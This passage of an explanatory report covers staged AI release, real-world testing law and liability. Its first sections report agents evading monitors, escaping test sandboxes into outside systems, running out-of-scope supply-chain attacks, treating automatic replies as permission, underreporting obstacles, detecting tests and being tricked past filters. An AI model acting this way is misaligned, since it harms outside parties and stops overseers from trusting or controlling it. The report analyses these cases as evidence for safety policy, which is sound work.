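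OpenAI also limits what Astra does as an agent. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), monitors check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses software tools. If a monitor detects something that looks unauthorised, it pauses the task for the user to review, or stops it if the customer is using Astra through their own software. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to try, so developers can't treat monitoring as a substitute for a model that stays within its limits.

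### When internal tests reach outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. The internal test therefore exposed people outside the company to a risk that customers' use of those products did not.

OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It resumed smaller work first, under stricter rules, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some experiments. This was a staged deployment inside the company, where exposure meant access to computers and networks.

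Other incidents in 2026 had different causes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's security tests because an outside contractor's test environment was misconfigured and left connected to the internet. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

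OpenAI explains that AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the filters. AISI meant the agents to attack only a simulated network, but it identified 19 events in which they went beyond it. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others involved Claude Mythos 5. Willison considers the result "entirely unsurprising" given those settings.

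Isolation failed in one of these cases, was missing by mistake in another and was missing by design at AISI. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of exposure for an agent. A single laboratory agent with strong hacking abilities, no filters and a route to real computers can do more harm than a chatbot with a million users. The behaviour also seems to extend beyond a few faulty models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its security tests by doing something forbidden or out of scope.

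### Astra with its filters off

Before Astra's release, AISI also asked it to carry out a security test with a limited scope, in a simulation with no connection to live systems. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against simulated targets outside that scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI made the limits clearer in the instructions.

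These results seem to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In OpenAI's own test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

All of these results can be correct, because each test put the models in a different situation. The replayed tasks are the closest to ordinary programming, so Astra is probably the safer model for that work. A test built around a known incident is weaker evidence, since a developer who has studied the incident is likely to have fixed that failure first. AISI's simulation showed that the improvement didn't carry over to every setting. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*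 (2026) saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

The 29.2% is not the failure probability of the released product. AISI had turned off the filters that are meant to block such attacks, and few customers ask for anything like this task. Suppose one task in 100,000 resembles AISI's, and the filters miss 1% of attacks. Both figures are invented. The rate for the product would then be

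0.00001 × 0.292 × 0.01 ≈ 3 in 100 million tasks.

If the filters missed 10%, it would be ten times higher. The test therefore gives only one of the three numbers a forecast needs, and even that number is uncertain because Astra may have behaved differently when it detected signs of a simulation.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person might have refused, so the result is more relevant to agents that work unattended than to those whose users read every request.

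AISI's next test measured what the models could do when told to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in all 11 that finished, while Sol always failed. By the same reasoning as the 3/*p* rule, 12 successes out of 12 support a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence, but only on this network.

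The network was small, had no human defenders, and gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had again turned off the filters, though this time it kept the models off the internet. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product had stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about ordinary customers, but the safety of the product then depends on the filters, so they need to be tested as thoroughly as the model.

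### The version OpenAI held back

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model told users what work it had done.

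This is good evidence that a stage gate can stop a company from releasing a product even when it has strong commercial reasons to do so. Outsiders have a harder time judging the gate, because OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as it wanted but didn't say how far it fell short of a fixed limit.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks later. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes tighter limits on hacking requests and a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks inside OpenAI and can stop them. Yet when reporting on its work, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Poor reporting was one reason GPT-6.1 was stopped, so OpenAI should publish the same measurement for all three versions to let outsiders see whether the problem shrank or the company accepted it.

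Early tests also found that GPT-6.2 was easier to trick into breaking its rules, and OpenAI responded by making it refuse more requests. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Both trends make it harder to carry out the checks before the next stage of release.

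### The case for gradual release and the objections

The main benefit of a restricted stage is that it gives defenders time. While only they had Mythos Preview, they could look for flaws and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that models with published weights are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so this head start probably lasts at most about that long. It helps only if software owners install the fixes.

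Competition can shorten the stages. GPT-2's staged release took nine months. Anthropic went from a restricted model to a filtered public one in nine weeks, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. These periods aren't strictly comparable, since the later releases kept the most dangerous abilities restricted. But Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes Astra's launch as an attempt to regain the initiative from Anthropic, and a company in that position has a reason to treat a week without incidents as sufficient evidence. If a company fixed each stage's length and criteria in advance, it would be harder for it to lower its standard of evidence unnoticed.

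Restricted access is also unequal. OpenAI declined to name the organisations that could use Astra's full abilities. Export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved. Restrictions can also make defenders' work harder. In the clearest example, safeguards on American models hindered Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the attack on its own systems, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights. OpenAI accepts that GPT-6.2's stricter limits impede some legitimate security research.

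Filters have little effect on some users' work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, with its safeguards on, scored 74.6%. Filters limit security teams more, though verification programmes like Anthropic's can help those that qualify. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would exclude them from the next release. A board might also choose a wider range of users than a company would, including small hospitals and firms in poorer countries, but it would need the expertise to judge who could use a dangerous model safely.

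The most serious objection to staged release concerns harms that a single user can cause. A canary release limits the damage from ordinary faults, but an attacker who uses the model to shut down a power grid does the same damage whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Suppose one user in a million would do this if they could. A stage with 10,000 users has a 1% chance of including at least one such person. A 1% stage of a product with 100 million users has a million users, which raises the chance to 63%.

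Vetting reduces this risk by admitting fewer people and excluding some of the dangerous ones. Some risk remains because someone may steal a vetted user's account. For unvetted users, the protection comes from the filters. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden hacking, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, someone who tried eight times would have about a 50% chance of getting past it at least once. Other filters would still have to miss the exchange, and OpenAI can close the accounts of people who keep trying. But money would be little obstacle for someone who got past every filter, since Astra's median run on AISI's simulated network cost $168.

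## Law and consent when testing happens in public

Releasing an AI system in steps exposes people to it before anyone knows how safe it is. Laws on testing determine who can permit the test, what the people exposed to it must be told, who can stop it, and who pays if the system injures someone.

### The European Union's two routes

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. Developers must show that such a system meets the Act's standards before they sell it. Testing in real-world conditions doesn't count as a sale, so a developer can try an unfinished system on real people first, inside or outside a regulatory sandbox.

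In a sandbox (Article 57), the developer works under a national authority's supervision for a limited time, following an agreed plan. The authority advises on risks and the law. If the developer can't reduce a serious risk, the authority can suspend or end the test. A developer who follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined, but can still be sued for any damage. The authority then writes a report, which the developer can use as evidence that the system complies with the Act.

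Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a developer testing outside a sandbox must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test can last six months, plus another six if the developer explains why it needs them. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. The developer must report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone dies. It must also reduce the danger immediately, or suspend or end the test. The authority can inspect without warning and order changes or a halt.

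Article 60's time limit protects participants but also restricts how much evidence a test can collect. It allows testing for one year at most, while the silent trial in the earlier example needed almost ten years to measure sensitivity in a small subgroup.

Participants must give informed consent before the test begins. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, a law firm's copy of the rule, lists the test's purpose and any likely inconvenience among the things they must be told. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved.

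*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both routes. Each member state now has until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to open a sandbox. The EU's AI Office may run its own sandbox for certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Article 60 used to cover only a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment. It now also covers products such as medical devices, although existing rules on testing those products still apply.

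The new testing provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. But the Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Until those duties apply, a company with new recruitment software has little reason to run an official test, because it can sell the software without meeting the high-risk requirements or getting consent under Article 61. Data protection and discrimination law still apply.

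A new Article 60a covers tests of AI in cars and aircraft. Member states can choose whether to allow these tests, and a regulator must explicitly agree to the plan. Article 60a applies most of Article 60's conditions but omits the requirement that outputs be reversible. The omission makes road tests possible, since the effects of braking too late can't be undone, but it also removes a protection where an error could be fatal.

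### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires different evidence depending on a device's risk and novelty. For most AI devices, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, while the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. To test a device that poses a significant risk, the manufacturer needs permission from the FDA and an ethics board, and normally the patients' consent.

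Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in February 2020, shows users how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. Narang and colleagues (2021) had eight nurses with no ultrasound experience each scan 30 patients with it. Experts judged that 98.8% of the 240 scans were good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. Three scans were inadequate, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 3.6% even if the scans were independent. They were not fully independent, because only eight nurses did them, and a ninth might do much worse.

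Caption Guidance was also one of the early devices with a predetermined change control plan. Under such a plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that each plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

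A sepsis model's plan might allow yearly retraining if the new version still catches at least 80% of septic patients in a test set that the developer hasn't seen. The plan should also limit the number of attempts, because if an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who tests ten such versions on independent samples has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The AI Act similarly exempts changes from a new assessment if the developer planned them and had them assessed in advance.

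After a medical device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, usually within 30 days. Such reporting works better for a broken pump than for a model that misses a disease, because the patient's decline may look like the natural course of the illness. The FDA can order further studies of some devices, but it has no general rule that manufacturers must keep measuring an AI model's accuracy. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure accuracy after a device is in use.

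### People who never agreed

Pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the street with a test vehicle the way patients can refuse to join a trial. Testing a car that passes 500 people a day would require asking each of them for consent, and a single refusal would keep the car off that road.

The AI Act doesn't clearly address this problem. It requires consent from the "subjects" of a test, defined as the people who participate in it (definitions accompanying *Article 60a*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A passenger clearly participates. If pedestrians do too, almost no driverless car could be tested on a public street. Regulators will therefore probably decide that pedestrians don't participate, which would leave the people with the least choice without the right to be informed or to withdraw.

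One defence of street tests is that pedestrians already accept risks from learner drivers, whom the state licenses on everyone's behalf. But regulators know from long experience how dangerous learner drivers are, whereas a company tests a new car partly because nobody knows how dangerous it is. The company also gets much of the benefit. The comparison is more convincing for a car with a trained safety driver than for an empty one.

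Hospital trials, like street tests, can also involve people who haven't consented. An unconscious patient can't consent, so US rules allow some emergency research without consent if the researchers consult the community and publicise the study beforehand. Hospital trials can have bystanders too, such as the CHARTwatch patients who might get less experienced nurses because the model rated someone else as high-risk.

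In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is a kind of experiment, because some of its risks become known only once society uses it. He gives 16 conditions for judging whether such an experiment is responsible, based on four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them fairly. The table applies eight of these conditions to a trial of hospital alerts and a trial of driverless cars.

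| Condition | Hospital alerts | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn | Met after offline tests and a silent trial | Met after simulation and tests with a safety driver |
| Risks are contained | A doctor can overrule an alert | Low speeds and few cars help, but a crash can't be undone |
| The experiment grows deliberately | Ward by ward | District by district |
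| Someone can adapt or stop it | Staff return to their usual checks | The company can recall the fleet |
| People know about it | Staff can tell each patient | Public notices miss visitors and children |
| A democratically legitimate body approves | Usually indirect, through laws on research | A public agency can hold hearings |
| People can withdraw | Patients can, if the hospital can exclude them | Pedestrians would have to avoid the streets |
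| Vulnerable people get extra protection | The trial can exclude them or check on them more often | Blind people and children still use the streets |

Van de Poel's other conditions include monitoring, clear responsibilities, expected benefits to society, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and compensation for harm that can't be reversed.

The street trial does worst on withdrawal and on protecting vulnerable people. Containment and gradual growth reduce these problems but don't solve them, because a pedestrian has no more choice in a small trial than in a large one. The best substitute for individual consent is a public decision in which local people have real influence, along with guaranteed compensation. California makes a public decision when it issues permits, but it expanded Waymo's service without the hearings that Los Angeles's transport department wanted. The framework has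 no rule for weighing a failed condition against the lives that safer cars might save, so two people could apply it carefully and still disagree about the same trial.

### Testing, approval and liability

Bystanders also have no contract with the developer, so they can't demand a lower price or a safer product because of the risk. Economists call harm to such people an externality. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare rules that might make a developer account for this harm. In the model, a more novel product is more useful, but its harm is harder to predict.

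Suppose a product would earn its developer 10 units, and any harm falls equally on ten parties, including the developer. There is a 10% chance that the product costs each of them 20 units. The expected harm is 0.1 × 10 × 20 = 20, so releasing the product without a test would cost society 10 units on average. The developer sees a different result:

| Rule | What the developer expects from releasing without a test |
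|---|---|
| No liability | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Liability for all harm to others | 10 − 2 − 18 = −10 |
| Liability up to the developer's revenue | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 |

If a developer is fully liable for harm, its expected payoff matches society's, so it won't release the product untested. But a company can't pay more than it has. If its liability is capped at its revenue of 10 units, a 10% chance of losing that much adds only 1 unit to its expected costs, so it releases the product untested.

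Testing alone doesn't stop a developer from releasing a product that harms others. Suppose a product is worth 10 units to its developer and harms ten parties equally, including the developer. If a test shows that the harm will be 5 units each, a developer with no liability still gains 5 by releasing the product, while society loses 40. A regulator could refuse approval, but the developer would still have too much reason to design risky products. If the harm is 0.9 units each, society gains 1 and the regulator approves, but the developer gains 9.1.

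Combining a mandatory test with liability works much better in this model, even when liability is limited. Once the test reveals the harm, the developer can see that it would lose its profit to liability, so it withdraws a harmful product without being told to. The main drawback is delay for products that were safe enough to release immediately.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Even a test on a tiny group of users must reveal the harm perfectly, and the regulator must be able to measure the harm and trace it to the product. The developer must be able to withdraw the product after the test and must agree with the regulator about the risks beforehand. A perfect test is the least realistic assumption, because a small test will usually miss a rare disaster.

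In a new version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which hasn't been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) now favour mandatory testing followed by regulatory approval, because developers may be more optimistic than regulators. In the example above, a developer who thinks the chance of harm is 1% instead of 10% expects to gain 8 units even with full liability (10 − 0.01 × 200), so the prospect of a lawsuit doesn't deter it. The regulator can't correct for this with a tax based on the developer's beliefs, because the developer would have a reason to lie about them.

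The new version also has a more realistic test, which may reveal nothing and never removes all doubt. Developers who ignore harm to others can run too large a test or skip it altogether. Under one plausible setting of the model, a regulator who values a test half as much relative to its cost would allow a quarter as many users.

The new result doesn't refute the old one. In the earlier version, approval failed because the developer chose how risky a product to design. The new version avoids that problem by assuming the product already exists. It also uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every policy, so an overcautious regulator would look ideal. Real developers choose their designs and tend to be optimistic about them, which is a good reason to combine testing, approval and liability. However, neither version includes that combination with both problems present.

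### Who can stop a test and who pays

The regimes differ more in who bears the loss than in who can stop a test.

| Test or use | Who can stop it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox | The developer or the supervising authority | The developer, if liability law holds it responsible |
| EU test outside a sandbox | The developer or the authority; participants can leave | The same |
| US trial of a medical device | The manufacturer, the FDA or the ethics board; participants can leave | The patient, unless the manufacturer agrees to pay or loses in court |
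| US medical device on sale | The manufacturer or the FDA; a hospital can stop using it | The patient, unless a lawsuit succeeds |
| Driverless taxis in California | The company or the state | The company or its insurer, if it is liable |

The power to stop a test is useful only to someone who knows something has gone wrong. Cruise's regulator could suspend its permits, but had to rely on the company for the video of the collision. Article 60's unannounced inspections are valuable for this reason, though a regulator that has approved a test by not answering within 30 days may be too busy to inspect it.

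An injured person may also struggle to win compensation. Where the law requires proof of fault, a developer can argue that it was careful because it followed a plan the authority had approved. US law doesn't generally require manufacturers to compensate people injured in trials. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks many lawsuits over the safety of devices with full premarket approval. The patient may therefore bear the loss if the FDA makes a mistake. Manufacturers have much less protection from lawsuits over devices that the FDA cleared as equivalent to older ones, which include most AI devices.

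Injured pedestrians can sometimes get compensation more easily than injured patients. In Germany, a vehicle's registered keeper is generally liable for injuries even without fault, and must have insurance. A similar rule for all public tests would at least spare bystanders having to prove what went wrong inside a system they never agreed to test. The developer would still need to find an insurer, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from companies' policies. A regulator could therefore require proof of insurance before approving a test.
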